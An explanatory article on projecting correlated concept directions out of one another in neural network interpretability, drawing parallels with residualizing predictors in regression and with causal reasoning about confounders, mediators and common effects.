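# Projecting out correlated concept directions and what gets lost

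## What concept directions are and why they overlap

In research on how neural networks work internally, a concept direction is a vector that researchers take to represent a concept, such as politeness, gender or the presence of a beard in a photograph. Directions for related concepts often overlap. For example, the vector for "beard" points partly in the same direction as the vector for "necktie". A common remedy is to subtract the overlap and treat what remains as the concept itself. The subtraction is simple algebra, but interpreting the result is harder and depends on why the directions overlapped.

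A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, often more than a thousand, called the activation at that layer. A language model first splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token its own activation. Each layer then revises that activation using the surrounding tokens, and the last layer predicts the next token. A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, so activations have distances and angles between them. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives the classic example: if "king" has one component along a "male" direction and another along a "royal" direction, then subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen".

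The idea that networks store concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. Many of these papers assume it to justify a method. The hypothesis is false as a claim about all concepts, since some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. Where it does hold, it holds for a particular network, layer, concept and dataset. In a network that had learned the board game Othello, linear classifiers told black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but told "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy.

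### Obtaining a direction and using it

Researchers usually get a concept direction in one of two ways. They may train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier that predicts a concept label from activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, and the list of weights serves as the direction. (In work on images this often bears the name "concept activation vector".) Or they may take the mean difference:

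v = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) finds a direction for each trait by averaging the differences in activations over 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the trait strongly and the other weakly. Another method trains a classifier, or probe, and uses its weights as the direction. The two methods generally disagree because the classifier's weights also compensate for noise and for whatever else varies in the data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that they also produce different kinds of object, because a probe gives coefficients for measuring an activation, while a mean difference is a displacement that one can add to it. Software stores both as lists of the same length, so they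 are easy to confuse.

A direction can also be used to read a concept or to steer the network. Reading means taking the inner product of an activation h with the direction v, which gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Steering means changing h to h + αv while the network runs and observing the output. Successful reading shows that the information is present, but not whether later layers use it. A direction can work well for reading but unreliably for steering. For example, *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found its personality directions useful for detecting traits, but their effect as steering vectors depended heavily on context, and explicit personality cues in the prompt overrode them.

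Let r be the gradient of one output, such as the score for a class or for a particular next token, with respect to the activation. Steering the activation by a small vector v then changes that output by about r · v. The vector r is called the readout, and it is the direction along which later computation is sensitive. Any part of v at right angles to r has no first-order effect on that output.

### Three meanings of "correlated"

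Calling two concepts correlated can mean that their labels co-occur in the data, as when pictures labeled "beard" are also labeled "necktie" more often than other pictures are. It can also mean that their directions have a high cosine. The cosine of vectors a and b is a · b divided by the product of their lengths, and it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Or it can mean that their effects overlap, so that pushing along either direction changes the same output.

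*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) compares label correlations with the cosines between attribute directions in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The same clusters appear in both. "Beard" and "necktie" have overlapping directions because both occur in pictures of men. "Smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" form another cluster, while the directions for "mustache" and "makeup" point away from each other. When the researchers added the "necktie" direction to the encoding of a face in an image generator, the face gained a mustache and eyeglasses along with the tie. These extra changes happened much less with a "necktie" direction trained to stay at right angles to the others.

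A direction fitted for "beard" can also include some of the network's vector for "man". Erogullari and colleagues fitted their directions by a least-squares method which, for yes-or-no labels, gives the mean difference up to scale. Suppose the network adds a vector m to the activation whenever a picture shows a man, and a vector p whenever it shows a beard. Suppose also, with invented figures, that every bearded face belongs to a man and so do 30% of the beardless ones. The mean difference for "beard" is then p + 0.7m. The same calculation for "necktie" gives the tie's own vector plus some other multiple of m. Both directions contain m, so they overlap even if nothing inside the network connects beards with ties.

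With language models, the labels are harder to control. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a positive cosine between the directions for "nervous" and "careless", which it attributes to texts in which anxious people are also inattentive. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) used examples written to show either warmth or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), but found almost none that registered as warm without being sycophantic, even after the researchers had set the two directions at right angles.

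Label counts, cosines and effects measure different things, as a few small cases show.

Two concepts whose labels co-occur can still have directions with a low cosine similarity. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. In one experiment, a network had two dimensions to store two pairs of features, and the features in each pair always appeared together. The network placed the two features in each pair at right angles, so their cosine similarity was zero. In such a network, pushing along one feature's direction changes another feature's reconstruction only through the inner product of their directions, so pushing along one feature in a pair doesn't affect the other. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found the same right angles between paired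 features in its own toy models.

The right angles require enough dimensions, though. With three pairs in two dimensions, the 2022 networks put the members of a pair side by side instead. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, got a similar result with realistic data, training networks to compress records of which of 10,000 words occur in passages of Wikipedia. Under tight compression, or with a training penalty on large weights, words that occur together got aligned directions. "Christmas" lined up with "December", and the months formed a circle. In a companion test with 12 artificial features, the circle disappeared once the network had 12 dimensions. The alignment comes from the network itself, not from how anyone estimated the directions, and it is useful because the presence of "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas".

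Directions can also overlap when the labels are independent. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives a simple example with three unrelated concepts in a two-dimensional space. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, and at least one pair must have a cosine of at least 0.5 in absolute value. Moving along one direction in that pair therefore changes the reading of the other, even though the two concepts occur together no more often than chance. Real networks have far more dimensions, but if they store more concepts than they have dimensions, as many researchers think, some of their concept directions must also overlap, though less strongly.

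A high cosine between two concept directions does not guarantee that they affect the output in the same way. For example, a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. If the output depends only on the second coordinate, the readout is (0, 1), so a unit push along b changes the output by 0.8 and a push along a does not change it. Directions at right angles can also have the same effect. With a readout of (1, 1), unit pushes along (1, 0) and (0, 1) change the output by the same amount.

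Measurements on real language models support this, most thoroughly for the first half. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built mean-difference vectors for 67 behaviours, steered three models with every vector that worked on its own behaviour, and had another model score the outputs on all 67. The cosine between two vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in these cross-effects, and the best of several refined similarity measures reached 23%. Cosine cannot fully predict these effects because it is symmetric and they are not. Among pairs of behaviours with a significant effect each way, 18 to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made the answers disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. The readout formula allows for this because each effect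 depends on the readout of the behaviour being affected, so the two effects need not agree. On a smaller scale, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that vectors taken from different question sets in one model had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 but no effect on its behaviour.

There is less evidence that different directions can share an effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the mean difference vector for each of five traits with the direction of greatest variation in the activations. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the two vectors led to nearly equal trait scores. But the scores would also be nearly equal if neither vector had much effect. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a series of steering vectors for reasoning, each orthogonal to the earlier ones, and accuracy fell with every new vector. The arithmetic shows that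 orthogonal directions can share an effect, but it is less clear how often they do in large models.

### Projecting one direction out of another

To project a unit vector a out of b is to subtract from b its component along a:

b − (a · b) a

For the two vectors above, a · b is 0.6, so projecting a out of b subtracts the shared component, 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0). This leaves the remainder (0, 0.8), which is at right angles to a. Projecting b out of a instead leaves (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48). Each remainder has length 0.8 and is at right angles to the other original vector, but the cosine between the two remainders is −0.6. Cleaning both directions this way therefore reverses the sign of their overlap and does not make them independent.

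The same formula can be applied to the steering vector or to the network's activations. Editing the steering vector means removing a from b and steering with the remainder. Editing the activations means subtracting each activation's component along a while the network runs. For example, if an activation h is (2, 1), adding b gives (2.6, 1.8), which also raises the component along a. Adding only the remainder of b gives (2, 1.8), which leaves the component along a at 2, the value the input produced. Projecting a out of h gives (0, 1), and an activation of (5, 1) would give the same result. Editing the steering vector keeps the experimenter from adding any of a, so it tests what the rest of b does. Editing the activations removes what the network computed along a for every input, so it tests how the network behaves when later layers have to work without a.

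The geometry doesn't show in either case whether the subtraction was right, because the cosine is 0.6 whatever the readout. If the readout is (0, 1), the effect of b is 0.8 both before and after the projection, so the shared component contributed nothing to it. If the readout is (1, 0), the effect falls from 0.6 to zero, because the shared component produced all of it.

Even when a shared component produces a direction's whole effect on a class score, it may not belong to the concept the direction is named for. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) generated pictures of coloured and textured shapes to control which properties occurred together. The directions for "red" and "triangle" had no positive cosine similarity when colour and shape were independent, but were almost the same when red and triangles only appeared together. In an intermediate set, only triangles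 could be red, but triangles also came in other colours. There, moving along the "red" direction raised the score for the class "striped triangles". That class depends only on stripes and shape, and the network misclassified none of the 2,374 test pictures that contained a striped triangle, so it is unlikely to have relied on colour. The score rose because the "red" direction contained a "triangle" component, which should be removed when the aim is to study red itself.

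Toxicity and negative sentiment are a harder case. Braun remarks that some of their overlap may be inherent, since toxic text is usually negative in sentiment. If projecting sentiment out of the toxicity direction weakens its steering effect, some of the original effect could have come from sentiment, or the projection could have removed part of what toxicity consists of. Similarly, the 0.6 deleted in the example of two vectors in the plane could be contamination or part of what makes the concept work.

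## What regression shows about separating correlated predictors

Statisticians have subtracted the overlap between correlated variables for more than a century, and they know in detail what this does. They do it in linear regression, which predicts an outcome by multiplying each predictor by a coefficient and adding the results. The coefficients are those that minimize the sum of squared errors. When predictors correlate, some researchers replace one with its residual, the part that the other predictors do not explain. This is called residualizing, or partialing in much of psychology.

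Residualizing one variable on another is the same operation as projecting one direction out of another. A variable's values across n samples form a vector with n entries. If two variables have mean zero, their correlation is the cosine between their vectors, and the residual of one on the other is what remains of its vector after projecting out the other's.

### The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem

Take an outcome y and two predictors x₁ and x₂, all with mean zero, and let e₁ be the residual from regressing x₁ on x₂. According to the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, the coefficient of x₁ in the regression of y on both predictors equals the coefficient in a regression of y on e₁ alone:

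β₁ = (e₁ · y) / (e₁ · e₁)

With more predictors, e₁ is the residual from regressing x₁ on all the others. Residualizing y in the same way does not change the coefficient on x₁. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) stresses that only residualizing x₁ is essential.

The regression on both predictors splits the outcome into y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + u, where the error u is at right angles to both predictors. Taking the inner product of each side with e₁ removes the x₂ term, because e₁ is at right angles to x₂, and the error term, because e₁ is a combination of x₁ and x₂. Since x₁ is e₁ plus a multiple of x₂, e₁ · x₁ equals e₁ · e₁. This leaves e₁ · y = β₁(e₁ · e₁), which is the theorem. *Bayesian Topic Regression for Causal Inference* (2021) proves it using the matrix M = I − X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, which removes the part of any vector that lies in the span of the predictors X. If X is a single unit vector,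 this reduces to the formula for projecting out one concept direction.

The theorem is named after papers from 1933 and 1963, but statisticians have known it since 1907, according to *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020). It is pure linear algebra and requires no assumptions about how the data arose, so it holds whether x₁ causes y, y causes x₁, or something else causes both.

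Suppose x₁, x₂ and y are standardized (mean 0, variance 1), and x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.6 with each other and 0.5 with y. Then e₁ = x₁ − 0.6x₂, which has variance 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 and covariance 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2 with y. The coefficient of x₁ is therefore 0.2/0.64 = 0.3125, and by symmetry x₂ has the same coefficient.

R², the fraction of the outcome's variance that a regression explains, is 0.25 for either predictor alone and 0.3125 for the two together. Adding x₁ to a regression that already contains x₂ therefore raises R² by 0.0625, which is the unique share of x₁. The unique share of x₂ is also 0.0625. The remaining 0.1875, or 60% of the explained variance, is the shared part, which either predictor could account for alone.

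Replacing x₁ with e₁ in the regression leaves the first coefficient at 0.3125, as the theorem requires, but raises the coefficient of x₂ from 0.3125 to 0.5, the value it has as the only predictor. The predictions don't change, because 0.3125e₁ + 0.5x₂ expands to 0.3125x₁ + 0.3125x₂. Residualizing x₁ has only reassigned the shared part to x₂.

### Correlated predictors and missing information

Researchers usually residualize because they worry about collinearity, or multicollinearity, which is strong correlation among the predictors. Its cost is a loss of precision. The coefficient of x₁ depends entirely on e₁, and e₁ varies less than x₁ does, so the data contain less of the variation that could reveal the coefficient. The variance inflation factor measures this:

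VIF = 1 / (1 − R₁²)

Here R₁² is the fraction of the variance of x₁ that the other predictors explain. In the example it is 0.36, so the factor is 1/0.64, or about 1.56. The standard error of the coefficient is 1.25 times what it would be with uncorrelated predictors and the same error variance, and a researcher would need 56% more samples to make up for it. At a correlation of 0.98 the factor is about 25.

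Correlation between predictors makes their estimated coefficients less precise but does not bias them. In *Collinearity isn't a disease that needs curing*, Vanhove (2021) simulated an outcome equal to 0.4 times one predictor plus 1.9 times another plus noise. He drew 10,000 samples of 50 observations with predictors that correlated 0.98, and another 10,000 with uncorrelated predictors. In the correlated samples, the estimates of the first coefficient varied widely and often had the wrong sign, but their average was still 0.4. The confidence intervals were wider by the right amount, so the regression output already reflected the uncertainty.

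On this view, collinearity is a lack of information. If two predictors almost always rise and fall together, few samples show what happens when only one of them changes. Rearranging the existing data cannot fix this. The sociologist Richard York, whom Vanhove quotes, names three remedies: find or create conditions in which the predictors correlate less, collect more data, or add variables that explain more of the outcome.

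Winship and Western (2016) accept this only in part, because collinearity also magnifies small errors in the model. Regression assumes that omitted causes are uncorrelated with the predictors. Suppose instead that the omitted causes have a covariance of 0.05 with x₁ and none with x₂. The coefficient of x₁ is then off by 0.08 when the predictors correlate at 0.6, but by 1.26 when they correlate at 0.98. In the second case, the coefficient of x₂ is off by almost as much in the other direction. These errors do not shrink as the sample grows.

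### What residualizing does to the estimates

Wurm and Fisicaro (2014), in *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does*, reanalysed an experiment in which ten people each read seven sentences. They predicted reading time in seconds from the number of words in the sentence and the number of new arguments (roughly, newly mentioned people or things). The two predictors had a correlation of 0.696. The table gives the coefficients, with standard errors in parentheses.

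| Regression | Words | New arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each predictor alone | 0.437 (0.090) | 1.512 (0.477) |
| Both predictors | 0.317 (0.110) | 0.664 (0.424) |
| Words residualized | 0.317 (0.110) | 1.512 (0.305) |
| New arguments residualized | 0.437 (0.079) | 0.664 (0.424) |

Residualizing a predictor did not change its own coefficient or standard error. The other predictor had the same coefficient as when it was the only predictor, but with a smaller standard error. New arguments had no significant effect in the ordinary regression on both predictors, but became highly significant once sentence length, measured in words, was residualized. That regression keeps only the part of sentence length unrelated to new arguments, so the result does not take sentence length into account.

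Many researchers had not realized that residualizing a predictor against the others in a regression leaves its own coefficient and t-value unchanged. Wurm and Fisicaro quote a 2012 article on speech production whose author residualized a measure of similarity between sounds against three other variables, "to ensure a true effect". The coefficient was 0.02 and the t-value 4.7 both before and after residualizing. The author found this reassuring, but the algebra guaranteed it. A reviewer of Wurm and Fisicaro's own paper suggested residualizing both predictors against each other, which would have changed their correlation from 0.696 to −0.696. The cosine similarity between two concept directions changes sign in the same way when each is projected out of the other.

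York reached a similar conclusion in 2012 with artificial and real data, and added that residualizing biases the coefficient of the predictor left intact. Whether "bias" is the right word depends on what the coefficient is meant to estimate. In the worked example, 0.3125 is how much y differs between samples that differ by one unit in x₂ and have the same x₁, while 0.5 is how much y differs when x₁ is free to differ too, as it usually does in the data. Vanhove also notes that the second figure is a biased estimate of the original coefficient but a sound estimate of something else. The gap can be large. In his simulation, residualizing the stronger predictor would move the coefficient of the weaker one from 0.4 to about 2.3, if both predictors have the same spread.

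*Unraveling Residualization* (Salmerón Gómez, García García and colleagues, 2024) gives the main defence of the method. They argue that when two predictors move together, nobody can change one and hold the other constant, so the ordinary coefficients do not describe what would happen. Residualizing gives predictors that can vary separately, and so "isolated effects". Their example is a standard model of US Treasury yields whose short-term and medium-term components correlate at −0.992, with a variance inflation factor of 64.61. For January 1985, the ordinary regression gave a long-term interest rate of −6.29, which makes no economic sense. After they residualized the medium-term component, the long-term rate was 15.26 and the short-term coefficient went from 14.35 to −6.54. They consider the negative sign consistent with theory.

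The example is less persuasive than it looks because the two regressions fit the yields equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer the second. The medium-term coefficient, which belongs to the component Salmerón Gómez and colleagues isolated, stayed at 30.93 with a standard error of 2.89. Only the short-term coefficient and the constant became more precise, and they now measure different quantities. But the two sides agree about the algebra, and the critics could accept Salmerón Gómez and colleagues' condition that a researcher should residualize a variable only if the residual means something in its own right.

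### When two predictors explain more together

In the worked example, the predictors explain less together (0.3125) than the sum of what each explains alone (0.5). With some other correlations they explain more than that sum, which statisticians call suppression. For example, if x₁ and x₂ each still correlated 0.5 with y but −0.25 with each other, they would explain 0.667 together.

Lynam, Hoyle and Newman (2006), in *The Perils of Partialling*, describe a classic case from 1941, in which psychologists used a test of mechanical ability to predict pilots' performance. The mechanical score predicted performance better once they added a test of verbal ability to the regression. The mechanical test had written instructions, so its scores partly reflected reading ability, which had little to do with flying, and controlling for verbal ability removed that part of the score. The psychologists could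 tell that the overlap was contamination because they knew how the test worked.

Suppression is a problem for the idea of shared variance because it can make the shared part negative. *Variance explained by different model components* (Xiang, Mur and Diedrichsen, 2025) gives an example with y = (1, 0), x₁ = (0.707, 0.707) and x₂ = (0, 1). Alone, x₁ explains half of y and x₂ explains nothing. Together they explain all of it, because x₂ can cancel the part of x₁ that is irrelevant to y. The shared part, computed as before, is 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5. Researchers often draw explained variance as overlapping circles, which can't represent a negative value. A shared part of zero doesn't prove that the predictors are uncorrelated either, since positive and negative contributions can balance.

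A coefficient can also have the opposite sign from its predictor's own correlation with the outcome. When two predictors both correlate positively with the outcome, the weaker one's coefficient is negative if the correlation between the predictors exceeds the ratio of the weaker one's correlation with the outcome to the stronger one's. Wurm and Fisicaro simulated predictors that correlated 0.32 and 0.22 with the outcome, which puts this threshold at about 0.69. The weaker predictor's average coefficient was 0.12 when the predictors correlated 0.35 with each other, −0.05 when they correlated 0.75, and −0.86 when they correlated 0.95. Vanhove objects that these simulations do not show what collinearity does to a fixed process, because holding the correlations with the outcome constant while changing the one between the predictors changes the true coefficients. The negative signs were therefore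 correct for the simulated data.

A 1990 textbook quoted by Wurm and Fisicaro states that suppression "rarely occurs in real data". Farmus (2019) found it in about 20% of instances, both in a review of 80 psychology articles and in 925 models of a clinical dataset, but used a broader definition that counts any substantial change in an association after adjustment. Suppression is common enough that nobody should assume a residual will be more weakly related to the outcome than the original variable was.

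### What a partialed variable measures

Clinical psychologists have also objected that a partialed variable may no longer measure what it is named after, even with unlimited data. Wurm and Fisicaro cite an example from basketball. Taller players get more rebounds, but this association disappears when a regression controls for weight. Height with weight removed measures how tall players are for their weight, and it's unclear what we can learn about height from it.

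If two variables have a correlation of r, regressing one on the other leaves a residual that correlates √(1 − r²) with the original variable. This correlation is 0.87 when r is 0.5, and 0.8 in the worked example, so the residual can seem like a close substitute for the original. Measurement error makes it a worse substitute, because partialing removes variance the two variables share but leaves the random error, which then makes up more of what remains. By a formula in Lynam and colleagues, if two scales correlate 0.75 and each has a reliability of 0.80 (meaning that 20% of its variance is error), their residuals have a reliability of only 0.54.

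To see what such residuals measure, the researchers gave personality and psychopathy tests to 696 prisoners. Of these, 332 also completed scales for reactive aggression, which responds to provocation, and proactive aggression, which is unprovoked and serves some purpose. The two scales correlated 0.80. The researchers computed a profile of how each scale related to 14 other measures, then recomputed it with the other scale partialed out. They compared each scale's two profiles using a similarity score, where 1 would mean the profiles were identical.

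The profiles of the original proactive and reactive aggression scales had a similarity of 0.981, which fell to 0.023 after partialing. The original proactive scale was far less similar to its own residual (0.406) than to the reactive scale. Before partialing, proactive aggression was associated with fearlessness but not significantly with coldheartedness. After partialing, the association with fearlessness disappeared and the one with coldheartedness became significant. A researcher who reports both fearlessness and coldheartedness as traits of proactive aggression is therefore describing two different variables, the original scale and its residual.

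The study chose scales that overlap heavily, so these changes are larger than one would expect elsewhere. But the amount of overlap did not reliably predict how much partialing changed a scale. The two factors of a standard psychopathy checklist correlated only 0.50, so each correlated 0.87 with its own residual. Yet the factor for impulsive and antisocial behaviour kept almost the same profile after partialing (0.976), whereas the profile of the factor for callous and manipulative traits changed substantially (0.201).

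Experts do not seem able to foresee such changes. For *Perils of Partialing*, researchers in clinical, social and personality psychology predicted how partialed measures of anxiety and depression, and of antisocial and borderline personality disorder, would relate to basic personality traits. Their predictions were poor overall, and accuracy depended on how strongly the original variables correlated and how much partialing had changed them. *The Questionable Practice of Partialing* (Hoyle, Lynam and colleagues, 2023) uses two simulations to show how partialing distorts variables and their relations. It advises against partialing, with rare exceptions, and recommends defining and measuring constructs so that nobody needs to partial them. This advice is stronger than the evidence from prisoners requires, since one of the checklist factors came through almost unchanged. The prisoner study, *The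 Perils of Partialling*, also allows partialing when the variables are reliable, narrow and only moderately correlated. *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* adds that controlling for the wrong variables can leave an estimate more biased than controlling for none.

### From variables to concept directions

The algebra of regression applies unchanged to concept directions, but the numbers have a different meaning. Let a and b be unit directions with a cosine of 0.6, and suppose that a unit push along either one raises some output of the network by 0.5. Projecting a out of b leaves b − 0.6a, and adding this remainder raises the output by 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 40% of the original effect. But the remainder has length 0.8, and many researchers would rescale it to length 1, which gives an effect of 0.25, or 50%. Dividing 0.2 by the squared length of the remainder gives 0.3125,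 the regression coefficient from before. The percentage of the effect retained therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the length of the vector.

The unique share of variance in the regression example was 0.0625 out of 0.25, or 25%, which matches none of these percentages. Explained variance is a squared quantity, and correlated predictors share a part of it that can't be assigned to either one. The effects of pushes, however, add to first order. The push along b is the sum of a push along 0.6a, which contributes 0.3, and a push along the remainder, which contributes 0.2. An experimenter can measure both effects, so there is no shared part to assign, but measuring the 0.3 does not show whether it is contamination.

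Regression and projection also use different measures of overlap. Regression uses the correlation between the scores a · h and b · h, which depends on how the activations h vary across a dataset, while projection uses the cosine between a and b, which does not. For example, if a = (1, 0), b = (0.6, 0.8), and the two coordinates of the activations have equal variance and a correlation of −0.75, then the covariance of the scores is proportional to 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. Residualizing one score on the other would change nothing, but projecting a out of b would still remove 0.6a. The two operations always give the same result when the activations' component along a is uncorrelated with their components perpendicular to a.

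There is one setting in which a regression coefficient does predict the result of steering. Suppose a researcher records both scores for many inputs and regresses the network's output on them. A push along the remainder of b leaves the score for a unchanged and raises the score for b by 0.64. This is what "holding the other predictor constant" means, except that here someone has actually done it. The effect of the push will be 0.64 times the coefficient of the b score if three conditions hold:

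- The output responds linearly to a push of this size.
- Whatever else in the activation affects the output is uncorrelated with both scores across the inputs.
- The vectors that define the scores are the same ones the researcher projects and adds.

The last condition fails when the scores come from probes and the pushes come from mean differences. In that case, projecting one mean difference out of another no longer keeps the probe's score fixed.

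Steering has an advantage over regression here, because an experimenter can add any vector to an activation but can't make a basketball player taller at the same weight. However, the network may never produce the resulting activation by itself, so it may still be unclear what the change means. Steering also depends on having enough data to tell the concepts apart. If two concepts nearly always occur together, few examples show one without the other, so the directions will be poorly estimated even before projection. With a cosine of 0.98, the remainder after projection has a length of only 0.2, so rescaling it to length 1 multiplies any error in it by five.

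The warning about names carries over most directly. A remainder is at right angles to the removed direction by construction, so a cosine of zero between them doesn't show that the projection worked, just as the unchanged t-value of 4.7 didn't show a true effect. A high cosine between the remainder and the original direction doesn't show that the concept survived either. The two checklist factors were equally close to their residuals by that measure, but only one still related to other traits as it had before.

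## Deciding which concepts to remove

Before computing a remainder, a researcher has to choose which concepts to project out, and overlap alone is a poor guide. Suppose a researcher is testing whether politeness in a request makes a language model more likely to comply, and the politeness direction overlaps with the friendliness direction. If the overlap exists only because friendly people tend to write politely, friendliness is a nuisance variable and should be projected out. But polite wording might instead lead the model to treat the writer as friendly and comply for that reason, in which case projecting out friendliness removes the effect being studied.

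A confounder is a variable that influences both the target concept and the outcome, creating a misleading association between them. A mediator is a variable through which the target affects the outcome. Friendliness could be either, so deciding to remove it means making a causal assumption. *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* recommends that researchers make that assumption explicit by proposing and defending a causal structure that includes the outcome, the predictors and the plausible confounders. *Let's DAG in*, a review of 245 articles in behavioural ecology, found that most of them added variables "to control for them" without saying why that was necessary.

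Research on neural networks has a similar problem. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. Readers could interpret roughly half of the claims as stronger than the method supported. In one example, activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request. The layer may be causing the refusal, but another concept in an earlier layer may instead be causing both the activations and the refusal.

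### Confounder or mediator

Let T be politeness, M the friendliness the model detects in the writer, and Y the model's compliance, all standardized. Suppose T and M have a correlation of 0.6 and compliance exactly matches detected friendliness, so that Y = M. Then T also has a correlation of 0.6 with Y. But a regression of Y on T and M gives M a coefficient of 1 and T a coefficient of 0, because the part of T that M does not explain, T − 0.6M, has a covariance of 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with Y.

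Suppose M is a confounder, with T = 0.6M + noise. Then making a request more polite without making it friendlier doesn't affect compliance, so the coefficient of zero is right and the correlation of 0.6 was misleading.

Now suppose M is a mediator, with M = 0.6T + noise. Raising politeness by one unit raises friendliness by 0.6, which in turn raises compliance by 0.6. This is the total effect of politeness on compliance. The coefficient of zero correctly measures only the direct effect, which is how much politeness affects compliance other than through friendliness.

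The correlations among the three variables are identical in both cases, so more data of the same kind will not distinguish them. The geometry doesn't distinguish them either. If t and m are unit directions with a cosine of 0.6, and m is the readout, then projecting m out of t reduces the effect from 0.6 to zero, whatever the reason t contains some of m. This is the same result as in the earlier example in the plane. Baird and Bieber (2024), in *The Epistemology behind Covariate Adjustment*, make the general point that adjustment removes shared correlation regardless of its cause. So if a coefficient shrinks after adjustment, or a steering effect shrinks after projection, that is not evidence of a confounder.

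A network adds a complication because it computes in stages. If later layers compute friendliness from politeness, the politeness direction at an early layer may contain little friendliness, so projecting friendliness out of it changes little. The later layers will still compute friendliness from what remains, so the edited steering vector can affect the output through friendliness. Projecting friendliness out of the activations at every later layer would block this effect.

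CV screening gives a concrete example of mediation. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) specified the causes behind several kinds of text, drew values for each concept, and had GPT-4o write texts with those values. In their CV data, gender influences a candidate's rating only through other concepts, such as education and work experience, so its direct effect is zero by construction. But changing gender and letting those other concepts change in response shifts the probabilities of the ratings by a total of 0.369 on average, more than half the figure for race (0.636). The predictions of a small language model trained on these CVs shifted by 0.361. Someone who projected education, experience and the other mediators out of the gender direction would be looking for the direct effect and would miss the indirect effect, which is the only one in these data.

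### Common effects and the order of events

A concept can also be a consequence of the target and of something else. Suppose that urgency and anger are unrelated in a set of messages, with unit directions u and a at right angles, and that both lead people to use exclamation marks. Let the direction for exclamation marks be an even mix of the two, (u + a)/√2. Projecting it out of u leaves

u − (u + a)/2 = (u − a)/2

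This remainder is equal parts urgency and the reverse of anger. If a model refuses angry messages more often and urgency does not affect its refusals, steering with u has no effect on refusals, but steering with the remainder reduces them because the projection added the reverse of anger. This mistake is easy to make because exclamation marks look like a harmless surface feature.

Statisticians call a common effect a collider, and *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation* lists colliders and mediators as variables that researchers should not control for. In *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem*, D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett (2023) built four sets of 100 data points to show how little researchers can learn about causes from summary statistics. The sets differ in how the variables cause one another, but in all four the slope of Y on X is 1 and X has a correlation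 of 0.7 with a third variable, Z.

| Role of Z | Slope without Z | Slope adjusting for Z | True effect of X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confounder | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Mediator | 1 | 0.00 | 1 in total, 0 directly |
| Common effect of X and Y | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Shares one hidden cause with X and another with Y | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

Adjusting for Z gives almost the same slope whether Z is a confounder or a common effect, but the slope is right if Z is a confounder and about half of what it should be if Z is a common effect. Z's correlation with the outcome is about 0.8 in both sets, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases either.

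Knowing when each variable was measured helps more. A cause comes before its effect, so D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues advise adjusting only for variables measured before the exposure. When they did this with versions of the data that recorded each variable twice, the slope was correct in every dataset except the one with two hidden causes, a pattern they describe as very rare in practice.

With language models, the rule is useful when the target concept describes the prompt and the other concept describes the reply. An apologetic tone in the reply cannot have made the prompt rude, so it is not a confounder of rudeness, however strongly the two directions overlap. The order of layers is harder to use, because two concepts read at the same layer have no order between them, and a probe that fails to find a concept at an early layer may just be weak.

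None of this lets a researcher choose the removal set automatically. *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research*, a review of published recommendations, rejects data-driven selection for causal questions because it ignores timing and causal structure, and says researchers must rely on subject knowledge instead. But *Principles of confounder selection* points out that nobody may know the complete causal diagram when there are many variables. Researchers usually lack such a diagram for the variables inside a network.

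### Parts, categories and near-synonyms

Some concepts overlap because of what they mean. Causal diagrams are less useful for these concepts because each variable in a diagram should be able to change while the others stay fixed, and a concept cannot change independently of its parts.

Thanking people is part of being polite. If the politeness direction is an even mix of gratitude g and other courtesies c at right angles to it, (g + c)/√2, then projecting out gratitude leaves c/√2. Steering with this measures the effect of the other courtesies, not the effect of politeness with a contaminant removed. It can be hard to tell whether a correlated concept is part of the target concept or a shortcut for it. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) built steering vectors from instructions to take risks and removed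 cues such as a preference for larger quantities, but noted that these cues "may express part of the intended task policy".

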